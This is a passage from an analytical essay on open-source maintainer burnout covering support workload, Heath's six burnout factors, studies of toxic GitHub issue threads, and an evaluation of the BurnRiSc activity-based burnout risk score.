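Asking maintainers how their work changed, and in what order, is quicker and cheaper than following them for years with burnout questionnaires. A maintainer can explain why a request that pleased her in the first year annoyed her in the fifth, though interviews can't establish how many maintainers are exhausted. The broad story is much the same across accounts. Someone writes a program because she enjoys programming, other people start to use it, and eventually answering them takes up much of her time.

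### From writing code to answering people

Geiger and colleagues asked their 37 interviewees about their history in open source, the work they did and how their roles had changed. They concluded that growth creates new tasks and also changes existing ones. Growth, as they define it, can mean more users, new kinds of users, more contributors, more code or more connections to other software, and each of these creates work.

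| Task | In a small project | In a large project |
|---|---|---|
| User support | A question is welcome, and the maintainer may learn from it | Questions come through issues, private e-mail and social media, and someone has to sort them |
| Reviewing changes | One person decides, often informally | Written rules, several reviewers and repeated revisions |
| Control of the code | The founder accepts every change | The founder has to trust others to accept changes |
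| Outside relations | Little or none | Events, and coordination with other projects |

The Linux operating system is an extreme case. Thousands of people contribute, but only its creator, Linus Torvalds, can accept changes into the official version. He relies on maintainers who each look after one part of the system and choose the changes for it. Some of them also delegate. He closely examines some of what they send him and generally takes the rest on trust. Handing over control can also cause conflict. One of Geiger and colleagues' interviewees described a tense period when contributors felt their leader's veto was slowing them down and the leader resisted giving it up.

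The shift towards support also appears in research that doesn't depend on maintainers' memories. Linåker and colleagues cite a study which found that maintainers of more mature projects put more effort into support and communication. This effort correlated with lower productivity and quality in general, but also with a higher rate of bug fixing. It may not have caused these differences, since a project in trouble may need more discussion.

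Maintainers can overlook support work even when they are the ones doing it. In Increment's *(Open) source of anxiety*, a maintainer of Babel, a widely used JavaScript tool, recalls counting only commits as real work, partly because GitHub's graphs showed little else. When the project thanked them in the announcement of a major release, they felt they hadn't done anything. A maintainer who thinks this way can spend a whole evening answering questions and feel they wasted the day. Geiger, Irani and colleagues add that existing inequalities can affect who is asked to do the less visible work and who gets the funding.

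### Why answering people is tiring

In *What it feels like to be an open-source maintainer*, Lawson (2017) imagines a few hundred people waiting in line outside the maintainer's door. When the maintainer finds some spare time and opens the door, the first person means well but has misunderstood how to use the software and has pasted in code without formatting it. After ten or twenty such visitors, the maintainer is exhausted, and more than a hundred people are still waiting.

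A maintainer's queue of issues can be depressing even when nobody in it is rude because, as Lawson points out, people don't open an issue to report that they are satisfied. Suppose a library has a thousand users and 1% of them run into trouble in a year. Its maintainer hears ten complaints. If the library improves until only 0.1% have trouble, but by then has a million users, the maintainer hears a thousand. The library can look much worse to its maintainer even though each user is a tenth as likely to have trouble.

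Lawson also describes a partner who notices the maintainer's bad mood after each session and asks why anyone would do something that makes them so angry. He writes in the second person, so it isn't clear how closely the details follow his own life. Other maintainers evidently recognized the details, since Clearleft's *open source* reports that most of the comments on the essay came from people who agreed. However, maintainers who didn't recognize themselves had less reason to comment.

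Geiger and colleagues heard similar things. One interviewee regularly did user support on weekday evenings and weekends, which took up a large part of their free time. Another traced burnout partly to notifications, which meant being "constantly reminded of the things that you're not doing." This second complaint is about more than hours, because a maintainer can take Saturday off and still know that the number of open issues is publicly displayed on the project's front page.

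How interviewees felt about support work also depended on who was asking. They were keen to help teachers who used their software in class, and one gave priority to contributors from related projects who had found a genuine bug. They resented doing similar work for a large technology company that sold a product containing their software but contributed neither money nor developers' time. One interviewee had met academic researchers with much the same attitude. A bug report from a teacher and one from a rich company may each take an hour, so counting issues doesn't fully measure the strain on maintainers. Several interviewees said that a few kind words made a real difference.

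Reitz (2026), in *The Maintainer Is the Interface*, considers these exchanges from the newcomer's side. He argues that a first-time contributor's first real contact with a project is the maintainer's reply, and that maintainers have bad days. Reitz, who worked on the Python tools Requests and Pipenv, admits to mistakes of his own. If he is right, overload can make itself worse, because a curt answer that saves the maintainer two minutes may put off someone who would have shared the work a year later. The developer whose 60 or so commits went unanswered is an example, but we can't tell from such stories how often this happens.

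### Heath's six factors

In *Burnout in Open Source*, Miranda Heath describes the five months of interviews and reading she did to explain burnout. Her reading included 50 pieces by people in the open-source community. She counts eight interviewees in a later talk, while It's FOSS reports seven interviewees and 57 pieces. Her 2025 report, which *Opinionated summary of the report on Burnout in Open Source Software Communities* quotes at length, names six factors in burnout: difficulty getting paid, workload, unrewarding work, toxic community behaviour, "hyper-responsibility" and pressure to prove oneself. She recommends paying developers, fostering recognition and respect, growing the community, and advocating for maintainers. Most of these recommendations address several factors at once, because Heath thinks the factors reinforce one another.

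Many of the developers described working a full-time job by day and on open source afterwards, and felt that companies were profiting from their free labour. According to the report, they rarely press for money because some see payment as a departure from the values of open source, and those who earn enough feel too privileged to complain. Heath recommends regular, predictable pay, since people can't plan their lives around occasional tips. Some of the developers she spoke to preferred a salaried job with hours set aside for open source, or some form of universal basic income. She also warns that maintainers could lose control of their project to a funder with too much influence, which would make burnout more likely, so she suggests that projects avoid depending on a single source of funding.

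*Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* questions who will pay, arguing that every attempt to get users to pay out of goodwill has failed at scale. In a 2026 talk with the same title as her article, Heath offers the Open Source Pledge as a good example. Its member companies promise maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ, and she puts the total for the past year at over $3 million. That would cover about 30 full-time salaries of $100,000, which is worth having but small for software that nearly every company uses. The pledge is an initiative of Sentry, the software company that funded her report, so her advice to pay developers matches her sponsor's campaign. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but Tidelift's respondents ranked pay only fourth among their reasons for quitting or considering it.

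Workload is the factor most closely related to user demand. According to the report, requests for support, fixes and features overwhelmed the maintainers of popular packages, many of whom worked alone and struggled to find capable contributors. Heath says that careless contributions take more effort to review than careful ones, and that AI coding tools are making careless ones more common. She compares open source to a "stealth" job, because people who began it as a hobby don't notice that they are now working a second shift.

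Her remedy is to add more maintainers, partly through mentoring, which gives newcomers confidence and senior developers a reason to trust them. She warns against treating maintainers as interchangeable. Even when several people on a team can do a task, they may leave it to the expert every time because that is easiest.

Some maintenance work would be wearing even if there were less of it. Many developers took up programming because they enjoy it, but maintenance involves less creative coding, more repetition and more managing of people. Heath argues that work people don't enjoy for its own sake needs some other reward, such as money or thanks, and that maintainers seldom get either. One developer she quotes would rather be remembered as a bad artist than as a good programmer. She therefore calls for more recognition. A man in the audience at her talk said that engineers at his company pass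 difficult customers on to him, and suggested that open-source projects might need someone like that too. Heath agreed that projects could recruit people with good social skills, even if they are weaker programmers.

Heath's definition of toxic behaviour includes insults and also demands from users who treat free software as a company's service. Other researchers have since coded and counted such messages, but Heath is concerned with their effect on maintainers, who can feel powerless or guilty after being shamed in public. She describes a "death spiral" in which exhausted maintainers lose their tempers more easily, the rudeness drives away newcomers and investors, and those who remain have more to do. She cites research for some of these steps, but she put the full spiral together herself. She recommends, among other things, that GitHub show users when one person maintains a project in their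 spare time, and that companies pay for coaching and mental health support.

Maintainers could escape much of this by ignoring people, but Heath argues that hyper-responsibility stops them. The report quotes one maintainer who asked, "if I leave who will do this?" Enjoyable work normally protects against burnout, but under heavy stress, people who care a great deal about doing a job well may ignore the signs that they need to slow down.

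Responsibilities can also conflict. Adam Wathan, who created the web design tool Tailwind CSS, laid off much of his staff because revenue was falling. He then declined a request to make the documentation easier for language models to read, because the documentation helped sell his paid products. Some users accused him of betraying open source. Heath recommends sharing responsibility and defining roles clearly, but not so rigidly that people lose control over how they work.

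There is less evidence for pressure to prove oneself. The report cites developers who felt judged by their followers, stars and contributions, and some who blamed GitHub's badges for turning work into a game. One podcast speaker kept going for fear of losing his place in a project's GitHub organization, until he could no longer continue. The Babel maintainer's disregard for anything but commits also suggests this pressure. But Heath did not discuss this factor in her talk, and the abstract of her October 2026 talk lists only the other five.

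### How researchers chose whom to ask

Heath looked for writing on burnout, so she mostly found people who had burned out. This approach works well for collecting possible causes but poorly for comparing them. If 45 of 50 essays on burnout complained about demanding users, but 90% of contented maintainers of equally popular projects had the same complaint, demanding users would not explain why some people burned out and others didn't. Heath also spoke to some developers who had avoided burnout, but far too few for such a comparison.

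At her talk, Heath asked how many people in the room had experienced burnout while working in open source. So many raised their hands that she guessed the share was higher than the 73% she had just quoted for software developers worldwide. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about burnout, so they were probably more likely than most to have experienced it. The 73% comes from a survey of more than 26,000 developers of both open and closed software, and it covers burnout at any point in a career. It therefore can't show that burnout is worse in open source than in an ordinary programming job.

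The essays also cover only maintainers who chose to write about their experience. Lawson and Reitz worked on widely used software and had readers. A maintainer who has 200 users and no blog, or who became too tired to write, is unlikely to appear in such a collection. It's FOSS reports that Heath herself cautioned that white men wrote most of her material, so she may have missed pressures that affect other groups.

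Geiger and colleagues recruited interviewees through personal networks, conferences, a call on Twitter, unsolicited e-mails and suggestions from earlier interviewees, and did not select people for being burned out. They aimed for variety, but 81% of those who gave their gender were men, and just over half lived in the United States. They asked about burnout and work–life balance, so it is unsurprising that burnout came up. They report that exhaustion was especially common among maintainers of larger projects, but give no count.

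These interviewees described the same mechanisms as the burnout essays, which is stronger evidence because two groups recruited so differently are unlikely to share an entirely false account of the work. The groups aren't fully independent, however. Geiger and colleagues note that many interviewees offered theories about open source in general, and that talks and articles on how to treat maintainers had become common. Some interviewees may have learned from such articles how to describe their own fatigue.

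Linåker and colleagues (2024) instead focused on projects with one or two maintainers, assuming these are the most likely to run short of labour. They list ten interviewees from nine projects. Eight interviewees came from projects of that size, and the other two, included for contrast, came from a project backed by a software company and one backed by a foundation. The researchers found three of the ten through their own contacts and the rest through recommendations. They stopped once new interviews added little, but people who recommend one another may think alike. Three of the ten worked on file-transfer programs that date from 1996.

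They also based their questions on a claim they already held, that securing enough labour can relieve a project's difficulties. To guard against bias, they wrote down reasons the claim might be false, such as maintainers already having all the resources they needed, and kept the questions open-ended. They took more care than most interview researchers do, but their questions still directed the conversation towards shortages.

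### Maintainers who last

The projects in that study began between 1990 and 2015, so the interviews are mostly about keeping established software going. Linåker and colleagues treat maintainers' labour as something a project can use up. They advise protecting maintainers' lives outside work and dealing with social pressure and toxicity early. They also emphasize funding, which can support maintainers and the wider community of contributors.

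They are more cautious than Heath about the benefits of a larger community. They cite earlier research in which occasional contributors were 49% of all contributors but made under 2% of the commits. Some of those commits were valuable, but the reviewing work may grow with the number of occasional contributors. Guidance for newcomers can reduce this burden and get more of their changes accepted. Even so, a project with one tired maintainer and 100 new contributors may be worse off than before, and it needs a second person who can review changes.

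Other maintainers protect themselves by limiting how much they do for others. According to Heath, developers who avoid burnout don't answer people who report a bug without a minimal example that reproduces it. They put as much effort into reviewing code as its author put into writing it, and they learn to say no. Some of the people they turn away will have found real bugs, but volunteers with a few hours a week can't answer everyone.

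Some maintainers keep going for years, though this doesn't prove they are content. Akihiro Suda, an engineer at the Japanese company NTT, writes in the Open Source Initiative's *maintaine.rs 2025 edition* (2025) that he has been a contributor and maintainer for almost a decade. He works on software that packages programs so that they run the same way on any machine, and started around 2016 after running into problems with it himself. Lawson also stayed around after his essay, and in *The changing Open Source landscape, one maintainer's perspective* he offers advice to "my fellow maintainers".

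The calmest account comes from an interviewee who helps run a large family of related projects. When Geiger and colleagues asked about avoiding burnout, work–life balance or advice for new maintainers, several interviewees first mentioned automated tests, and this one required them for every project in the family. Some of the interviewee's own packages had gone more than two years without an update "because things just work", and an e-mail would arrive if something broke. This was possible because of the tests, but also because the software evidently needed few changes. The maintainer of a library that has to support each new AI model would get such e-mails far more often.

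## Hostile and demanding messages in issue threads

Interviews and essays can describe how hostile messages affect maintainers, but not how common those messages are. Issue threads are public, so researchers have searched them for toxicity, meaning insulting, hostile, entitled or otherwise abusive language, and found it in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. Toxicity often follows an unfixed bug or an unanswered question, so overload and hostility could reinforce each other. There is some evidence for parts of that loop, but very little that hostility makes maintainers quit.

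*Stress and Burnout in Open Source* (Raman, Cao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an exchange about AngularJS, a tool for building web applications. A user reported a bug and complained of waiting two years for the project to get one feature right. A maintainer replied "What kind of attitude is that?" and pointed out that the user had had two years to contribute the code. Nobody swore, so a program that looks for rude words would probably have missed the exchange.

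### How researchers find toxic threads

*Did You Miss My Comment or What?* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) defines toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Other researchers use much the same definition. The person labeling a comment has to guess whether it is likely to make someone leave, and nobody checks whether anyone did.

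Toxic threads are so rare that Raman and colleagues found none among 300 randomly chosen threads. They found more among threads that maintainers had locked as "too heated", which stops outsiders from commenting, and threads where a maintainer had used the word "attitude". Of 386 threads collected in these two ways, 167 contained a toxic comment. The researchers used about half of their labelled data to train a program to classify comments.

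General-purpose toxicity detectors are trained on text such as Wikipedia's discussion pages, where "kill" and "abort" suggest toxicity, but programmers routinely use these words for stopping processes and operations. To correct for this, Raman and colleagues identified words much more common in GitHub issues than in ordinary English. Whenever their program flagged a comment, they replaced those words with a neutral filler and ran it again. Even so, when they checked 100 flagged issues from a random sample, half were false alarms. On a separate test set, the program also missed about two-thirds of the toxic comments.

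Bug reports cause further trouble for toxicity detectors because users paste in stack traces, the lists of function calls that a program prints when it crashes. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (Imran and Sarker, 2025) reports that ".ass", a file extension for subtitles, and "nerd-font", a family of typefaces, both set off its detectors. Human judgement can be odd too, since the paper counts mentioning a program with a profane name as a type of toxicity and reports two such threads.

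Newer language models can make the opposite mistake and miss toxic conversations. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) tested a 120-billion-parameter model on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. It got all 696 non-toxic ones right but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones.

For their own study, Rahman and colleagues used a smaller model to label 124,757 conversations and score each one for features such as escalation and subtle criticism. A second program used the scores to pick out 1,874 conversations that the model had probably mislabeled. Two of the researchers read these and changed 169 labels, nearly always from non-toxic to toxic. They then checked 5,000 of the remaining conversations and found 11 errors, so the study's labels are probably the most reliable of any large study cited here.

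### What people write, and who writes it

Miller and colleagues studied 100 toxic issues, spending 15 to 30 minutes on a typical one. They drew 20 from each of five groups: issues whose opening post an automatic detector had flagged, issues with a flagged reply, issues where someone mentioned a code of conduct, locked issues and deleted issues. They took no more than two from any project. This gave them variety, but it means their percentages don't describe toxic issues on GitHub in general. They classified the first toxic comment in each issue, sometimes under several headings.

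| Type of toxicity | What it covers | Issues out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting | Scorn or offensive language, usually aimed at a person | 55 |
| Entitled | Demands made as if the user had paid or had a contract | 25 |
| Unprofessional | Crude jokes, self-insults and similar remarks, often with no ill intent | 23 |
| Arrogant | Imposing a view on others from a position of supposed superiority | 21 |
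| Trolling | Destructive comments with no constructive purpose | 17 |

Entitlement is the type of hostility that distinguishes open source from other online communities. Miller and colleagues compared their results with research on Reddit, Wikipedia, Twitter and the programming forum Stack Overflow, and found no sign that entitlement was a common problem there. They attribute entitlement in open source to users assuming that free software comes with free support, although the maintainer never agreed to provide any. Users insisted that their requests take priority, or complained that features were arriving too slowly. The researchers found no entitled comments in the least popular projects, possibly because users expect less of them.

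A much larger study found far less entitlement. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, ran a detector built for software discussions on 101.5 million pull request comments from 2,828 GitHub projects. They read 600 of the flagged comments and judged 532 toxic. Of these, 58% contained profanity and only 3.2% were entitled. They attribute the difference to the earlier sample, which they describe as 100 locked issues, but only a fifth of that sample came from the search for locked issues. A likelier reason is that people who want something from a project open an issue, whereas pull requests are mostly discussions between people who write code. This fits Imran and Sarker's study of bug reports, which classified 14 of 81 toxic threads (17%) as entitled.

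Anonymous trolls wrote a minority of the toxic comments. In the sample of 100, 13 came from new or almost unused accounts, 39 from people who had opened issues before but had no public code on GitHub, and 16 from experienced developers who had never contributed to the project. Another 19 came from project members, though Miller and colleagues count anyone who has ever contributed code as a member. Members were usually responding to a demand or complaint, and their language was milder.

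Rahman and colleagues looked at the 16 people who had each taken part in at least ten toxic conversations. Fifteen had permission to change a project's code, and all 16 had written toxic comments themselves. One told a user to stop begging for features and "Get a life". Maintainers take part in far more threads than most users do, so this doesn't show that they are ruder than everyone else. Sarker and colleagues found that a comment was less likely to be toxic if a project member had written it.

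### How a thread turns

Most toxic threads in the samples built from locked issues began civilly. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2026) traced 159 of them back to the point where the discussion first derailed, typically around the fourth comment. The first toxic comment typically came around the eighth. It appeared within 24 hours of the derailment in 64% of threads, but took more than a week in a quarter of them.

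The early signs of toxicity are mild. Comments where a discussion began to turn toxic contained more uses of "you" and "not" than ordinary comments, and more questions beginning with "why" or "how". Their most common uncivil tones were bitter frustration (43%) and impatience (23%). Only 6% were insulting, compared with 25% of the toxic comments that came later. The most frequent trigger was trouble using the software, followed by technical disagreement and misunderstanding.

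A maintainer who notices the impatience may therefore have time to respond before the insults start. But Imran and colleagues left out threads that opened with a toxic post and another 34 in which toxicity appeared without warning, and a polite early reply can't prevent those. Replying early also takes time that an overloaded maintainer doesn't have.

### Rare overall, but unevenly shared

Estimates of the rate of toxicity depend on what researchers count. Raman and colleagues estimated that about 6 in every 1,000 issues were toxic between 2012 and 2018, and that the rate fell over that period. Rahman and colleagues found 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76% of those they collected from 2024 and January 2025. They warn that the methods differ too much to conclude that toxicity has risen since.

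Extrapolating from their searches, Miller and colleagues estimate that at least 1.3 of every 1,000 comments are toxic. Sarker and colleagues report 7.4 per 1,000 in pull requests. Their figure is higher partly because they deliberately added 439 gaming projects, where swearing is common. Gaming projects were about seven times as likely as others to fall into their high-toxicity group.

Even a toxicity rate of 0.76% can be a burden when one person receives all the toxic messages. The hypothetical maintainer in the queue example received 36 items a week, or nearly 1,900 a year. If each became a conversation and 0.76% of those were toxic, the maintainer would face about 14 toxic conversations a year, or more than one a month. A team of 23 that divided them evenly would have fewer than one per person each year, and could pass an unpleasant thread to whoever felt most able to handle it.

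Small teams seem to get more than their share of toxic issues, though the pattern is less clear than it appears from the headline numbers. Rahman and colleagues grouped 340 projects by the number of new issues they received and the share of those issues that were toxic. As a proxy for team size, they counted the discussion participants who had permission to change the code.

| Group of projects | Number of projects | Median number of such people |
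|---|---|---|
| Few issues, high toxicity | 21 | 1 |
| Few issues, low toxicity | 292 | 4 |
| Many issues, low toxicity | 27 | 23 |

The gap between 1 and 23 is large, but the comparison is unfair because a busy project has more discussions for its maintainers to appear in. Comparing 1 with 4 is fairer, since both groups had few issues. Even then, a handful of bad threads can put a quiet project in the high-toxicity group. Individuals, rather than organizations, owned a third of the projects in that group and about an eighth of the other quiet ones. A lone owner may attract more hostility, have nobody to calm things down, or be the rude one. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

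Popularity also increases a maintainer's exposure to toxic comments. Sarker and colleagues found that toxicity was more common in projects with more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. The number of issues a month made no significant difference to the share of comments that were toxic, but if that share stays the same and the number of comments doubles, a maintainer still reads twice as many toxic ones.

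These counts also leave out much of what wears maintainers down. Messages from the well-meaning people with problems in Lawson's queue would score close to zero for toxicity. Messages that are merely impatient often fall below the threshold too, and a polite reminder certainly does, even if it is the tenth.

Maintainers also can't simply skip hostile messages. Only 7 of the 100 toxic issues that Miller and colleagues studied drew no visible reaction. In 58, maintainers or others tried to discuss the complaint, which led to a constructive conversation in 32 cases and more toxicity in 19. Maintainers often looked patiently for a real bug behind the insults, which is good for the software but takes time and self-control.

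### Does hostility feed the backlog?

In the suspected loop, a maintainer falls behind and users get angry about the wait. Their anger makes the maintainer withdraw, which makes the wait longer. Heath's "death spiral" is similar, except that the exhausted maintainers lose their tempers.

The link from delay to anger has the best support, because angry users often say what they are angry about. One user, unhappy with the response time, opened a new issue just to ask "did you miss my comment or what?" Miller and colleagues' sample of 100 included 29 cases in which someone had trouble with the software, and in 12 of those, toxicity appeared only after maintainers had failed to respond or solve the problem immediately. Imran and Sarker found that in 17 of 81 threads, a user thought a bug was critical and the maintainers dismissed it or left it waiting. One user complained that a bug had existed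 "for nearly half a decade" while the developers worked on things the user considered useless. The coordinated pressure on the maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool, showed that such complaints aren't always sincere.

These examples don't show how many people waited just as long and stayed polite. Sarker and colleagues compared 6.3 million pull requests from projects other than games and found that longer reviews were more likely to contain a toxic comment. Each step up on their scale of review time was associated with 11% to 20% higher odds, depending on how active the project was. The researchers note that this is a correlation. Their measure of review time covers the whole review, including the time after any toxic comment, so an argument could have prolonged the review rather than resulted from the delay.

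Projects that resolved more of their issues were more likely to belong to the low-toxicity group. The researchers measured the percentage of issues resolved, not how quickly, so this result doesn't show that faster fixes keep users calm. A higher resolution rate also distinguished low-toxicity projects sharply from medium ones (an odds ratio of 0.204) but hardly at all from the most toxic ones (0.985). If resolving issues steadily reduced hostility, the difference between the low-toxicity and most toxic projects should be the larger one.

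The evidence that hostility makes a problem less likely to be solved is weaker. Imran and Sarker found that 36 of their 81 toxic bug threads ended with the bug resolved. Of the 24 threads where more toxic comments followed the first, 6 ended this way, compared with 30 of the other 57. Only 29% of the toxic reports had a link to a pull request, compared with 36% and 40% of bug reports in two earlier studies by other researchers.

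They conclude that toxicity harms bug fixing, and maintainers may well avoid unpleasant threads. But an unfixed bug also gives people more time and reason to be unpleasant. The two earlier studies covered different projects. The researchers read another 122 threads that they judged non-toxic but don't report how many of those bugs were resolved, so we can't tell whether 36 out of 81 is low.

If a maintainer does withdraw, delays grow almost automatically as long as requests keep coming and nobody takes over. This prediction comes from the queue model, and none of these researchers followed a project to see whether it happens. Users may leave too, which would shrink the queue.

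None of these studies directly tests whether hostility leads people to quit. Miller and colleagues say their method can't reliably measure harm. They chose not to interview the people involved, partly to avoid reviving bad memories. Rahman and colleagues leave hostility's effect on contributor retention for future work.

GitHub's 2024 survey comes closest to measuring how often hostile users drive maintainers out. According to Imran and colleagues, 64% of developers in the survey had experienced or witnessed negative interactions, and 21.4% said that such interactions had led them to stop contributing. The wording leaves open whether the 21.4% is a share of all respondents or only of the first group, in which case it amounts to about 14% of all respondents. The survey also covers developers in general, so its figures would include someone who gave up on a project after a maintainer was rude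 to them, which is a different problem.

Some people in open source name hostility as their reason for leaving. Miller and colleagues report that a leader in the Perl programming language community stepped down in 2021, citing "continuous bullying and hostility". The conflict seems to have been within the community rather than with users. The former maintainers who replied to Coelho and Valente rarely mentioned conflict among developers or demand from users. So hostility can drive a maintainer away, but nobody has shown that this happens often.

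A better test would follow maintainers after they receive a toxic message and compare them with similar maintainers who haven't received one. Finding a similar group is hard, because someone who is already exhausted may answer late, get angry messages because of it, and then leave. The messages would predict the departure even if they didn't cause it.

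## Signs of burnout and departure in public activity records

Researchers can use GitHub's dated records of what people did and wrote to study past burnouts, which they can't go back and survey. BurnRiSc (Sanko and colleagues, September 2026) estimates a contributor's burnout risk from their public activity in a project. In a small test, the scores rose before most disclosed burnouts, but enough other contributors also scored high that false alarms would be common. Public records are better for detecting that a project has lost its main developers, but they don't show why those developers left.

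### From activity to a monthly score

BurnRiSc follows the two scales of the Oldenburg inventory, exhaustion and disengagement. For each scale, the researchers chose seven signals based on earlier studies of fatigue and withdrawal.

| Signs of exhaustion | Signs of disengagement |
|---|---|
| More activity outside usual hours | Fewer commits |
| Slower merging of pull requests | Fewer reviews |
| Phrases similar to "running on empty" | Phrases similar to "you decide" |
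| Flatter emotional tone | More negative tone |
| Less energetic wording | More "I" and less "we" |
| Less varied vocabulary | More pull requests closed without merging |
| Fewer new words | More pull requests opened and never closed |

Some contributors make hundreds of times as many commits as others, so BurnRiSc compares each person only with their own past. Suppose a maintainer has 40 earlier months on record, and the share of her activity outside her usual ten-hour window is higher this month than in 34 of them. Her level score for that signal is 34/40, or 0.85. BurnRiSc also measures how steeply the share has risen over four months and ranks that slope against her earlier ones. If it is steeper than 75% of them, her trend score is 0.75, and the two scores average 0.80.

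The program smooths this average over several months, so that one hectic month counts for less, and then converts it with an S-shaped curve:

signal score = 1 / (1 + e^(−8(x − 0.65)))

Here x is the smoothed average. If hers stays at 0.80, she scores 0.77 on this signal, while someone at the middle of their own range (0.50) scores 0.23. The program takes a weighted average of the seven signals on each scale, then averages the two scales into a monthly Burnout Risk Score between 0 and 1.

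An optimization program chose the weights that best separated people who had disclosed burnout from other contributors. Off-hours activity had the largest average weight across four versions of the fit, at 2.67, followed by commit volume at 2.42 and phrases expressing exhaustion at 1.32. Reviews and rejected pull requests got only about 0.09 each. The low weight on reviews is a weakness in a tool meant for maintainers, who spend much of their time reviewing. A maintainer who writes less code because she is busy reviewing other people's would look disengaged, and her extra reviews would barely change her score.

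### The test on 68 contributors

Sanko and colleagues chose ten repositories in which at least one contributor had publicly disclosed burnout. From 100 leading contributors, they kept the 68 who were human and had at least three years of history. Ten of these had disclosed burnout. Another 12 had not, but their activity had fallen to half its peak or less for at least two months. The remaining 46 served as a comparison group.

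BurnRiSc flags a contributor whose score stays above 0.412 for at least three months in a row. It flagged 6 of the 10 contributors in the two years before they disclosed burnout, giving 6 to 15 months' warning. The researchers then also counted people whose highest score ever was above the threshold and fell within those two years, which raised the total to 8. The other two had flags 40 and 52 months before disclosure, too early to be of much use. Ten of the 17 flags across all ten people fell outside the two years before disclosure. Some of these may mark other bad periods that nobody wrote about.

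In the comparison group, 11 of 46 people (24%) crossed the threshold at some point. Some of them may have burned out without saying so. But a false-alarm rate of roughly a quarter was partly built in, because the researchers had set the threshold midway between the score that a quarter of the comparison group exceeded and the score that three-quarters of the activity-collapse group exceeded.

The weights are also uncertain, because ten cases are very few for choosing fourteen of them. Sanko and colleagues limited the problem with a penalty that pulled the weights towards preset values. They also added the activity-collapse group, hoping it would help to order the scores. The program maximizes this sum of differences between the groups' median peak scores:

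(collapse − comparison) + (disclosed − collapse)

The collapse group's median cancels out, leaving only the difference between the disclosed cases and the comparison group. So the twelve extra people affected the threshold but not the weights.

For a fairer test, the researchers held out each disclosed case in turn and refitted the weights without it. Seven of the ten still had a higher peak score than 80% of the comparison group. If the scores were unrelated to burnout, only about two would have. This is the best evidence that BurnRiSc detects something real, though with ten cases the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. The test can't show whether BurnRiSc gives early warning, because it uses each person's highest score at any time. In the main analysis, two of the ten people's scores peaked after they had disclosed burnout.

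BurnRiSc doesn't simply pick out the busiest people, since peak scores correlated only weakly with a separate measure of activity (0.26).

### How many flags would be right?

Sanko and colleagues report that 16 of the 27 people above the threshold belonged to the disclosed or activity-collapse groups, although their other counts imply 20 of 31. Either way, the share is about 60%, but those two groups made up a third of the sample, which may be far more than in an ordinary set of maintainers.

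Suppose that 10 of 100 maintainers are burning out. This figure is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. If BurnRiSc detects 80% of them, it flags 8. If it also flags 24% of the other 90, that adds about 22 false alarms. Only 8 of the 30 flags, or 27%, are right. The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

| Burning out, out of 100 (assumed) | True flags | False flags | Missed | Share of flags that are right |
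|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 22 | 2 | 27% |
| 25 | 20 | 18 | 5 | 53% |
| 40 | 32 | 14 | 8 | 69% |

The two rates aren't quite comparable. The 80% covers the two years before disclosure, while the 24% covers a contributor's whole history, so the false alarm rate in any two-year period would be lower. But both rates come from the same people the researchers used to set the weights and threshold, and a score usually does worse on new people.

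Sanko and colleagues accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases, because a false alarm should lead only to a brief, friendly check-in. That trade-off is reasonable if nothing else follows, but with these error rates, it would be wrong to take away someone's responsibilities because of a flag.

### Other reasons for the same signals

Working at odd hours is normal in open source. The *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), an analysis of activity on GitHub, found that company developers' activity fell at weekends and on holidays while open-source activity rose. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018) examined commit times in 86 open-source projects and one company's product. About two-thirds of the most active developers kept office hours, but the rest worked mostly from noon to midnight, weekends included. It concluded that detecting stress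 from working hours requires a separate baseline for each person.

BurnRiSc has such baselines, but they can't show why someone's habits changed. A maintainer who starts a full-time job may move her open-source work to the evening and do less of it. Both of the strongest signals would then rise, even if she is happy. The reason people most often gave Miller and colleagues for leaving was a new job, so this could be a common source of false alarms.

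*Individual Differences Limit Predicting Well-being and Productivity Using Software Repositories* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2021) compared activity records with how developers said they felt. A team at a Finnish software company was sent a short daily questionnaire for about eight months, and eight developers gave 526 responses about stress, hurry, sleep and other aspects of their work. The researchers tried to predict each morning's answers from the previous working day's commits, chat messages, customer meetings and test failures.

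These records explained 2% or less of the variation in the answers when one model covered everyone, and up to about a quarter when each developer had a separate model. Across the group, more output was associated with more hurry the next day, but for one developer it was associated with less. These results support BurnRiSc's use of personal histories but count against its use of the same weights for everybody. The comparison is imperfect because Kuutila and colleagues measured daily moods, whereas burnout develops over months.

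Research on doctors measures burnout more directly, by comparing logs of their activity in hospital computer systems with burnout measurements. In *Electronic Health Record Use Patterns Among Well-Being Survey Responders and Nonresponders*, a model based on these logs achieved an AUROC of 0.63. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen burned-out doctor above one who isn't burned out, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers judged the result too weak for decisions about individuals, which typically require at least 0.8. *Detecting Burnout Among Undergraduate Computing Students with Supervised Machine Learning* describes an earlier study of 88 trainee doctors in which the best model reached only 0.595. BurnRiSc may do better because GitHub records include what people write as well as what they do. Nobody has compared its scores with the same people's answers to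 the Oldenburg questionnaire, but Sanko and colleagues plan to.

Their disclosed cases may also be unusually easy to detect. The researchers found them by searching GitHub for words such as "burnout" and "tired". People who announce their burnout in public may also be more likely to write about exhaustion beforehand, which BurnRiSc counts as a signal, so the scores may work less well for maintainers who say nothing. AI use can also hide signs of burnout, because a language model can disguise a tired person's writing style and a coding assistant can keep up the number of commits while its user loses interest.

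The three-year requirement excludes newcomers and everyone on a project less than three years old. The formulas need only a few months of data, and the researchers chose three years to be cautious. They could shorten the requirement, but the scores would be less stable.

### Who sees the score

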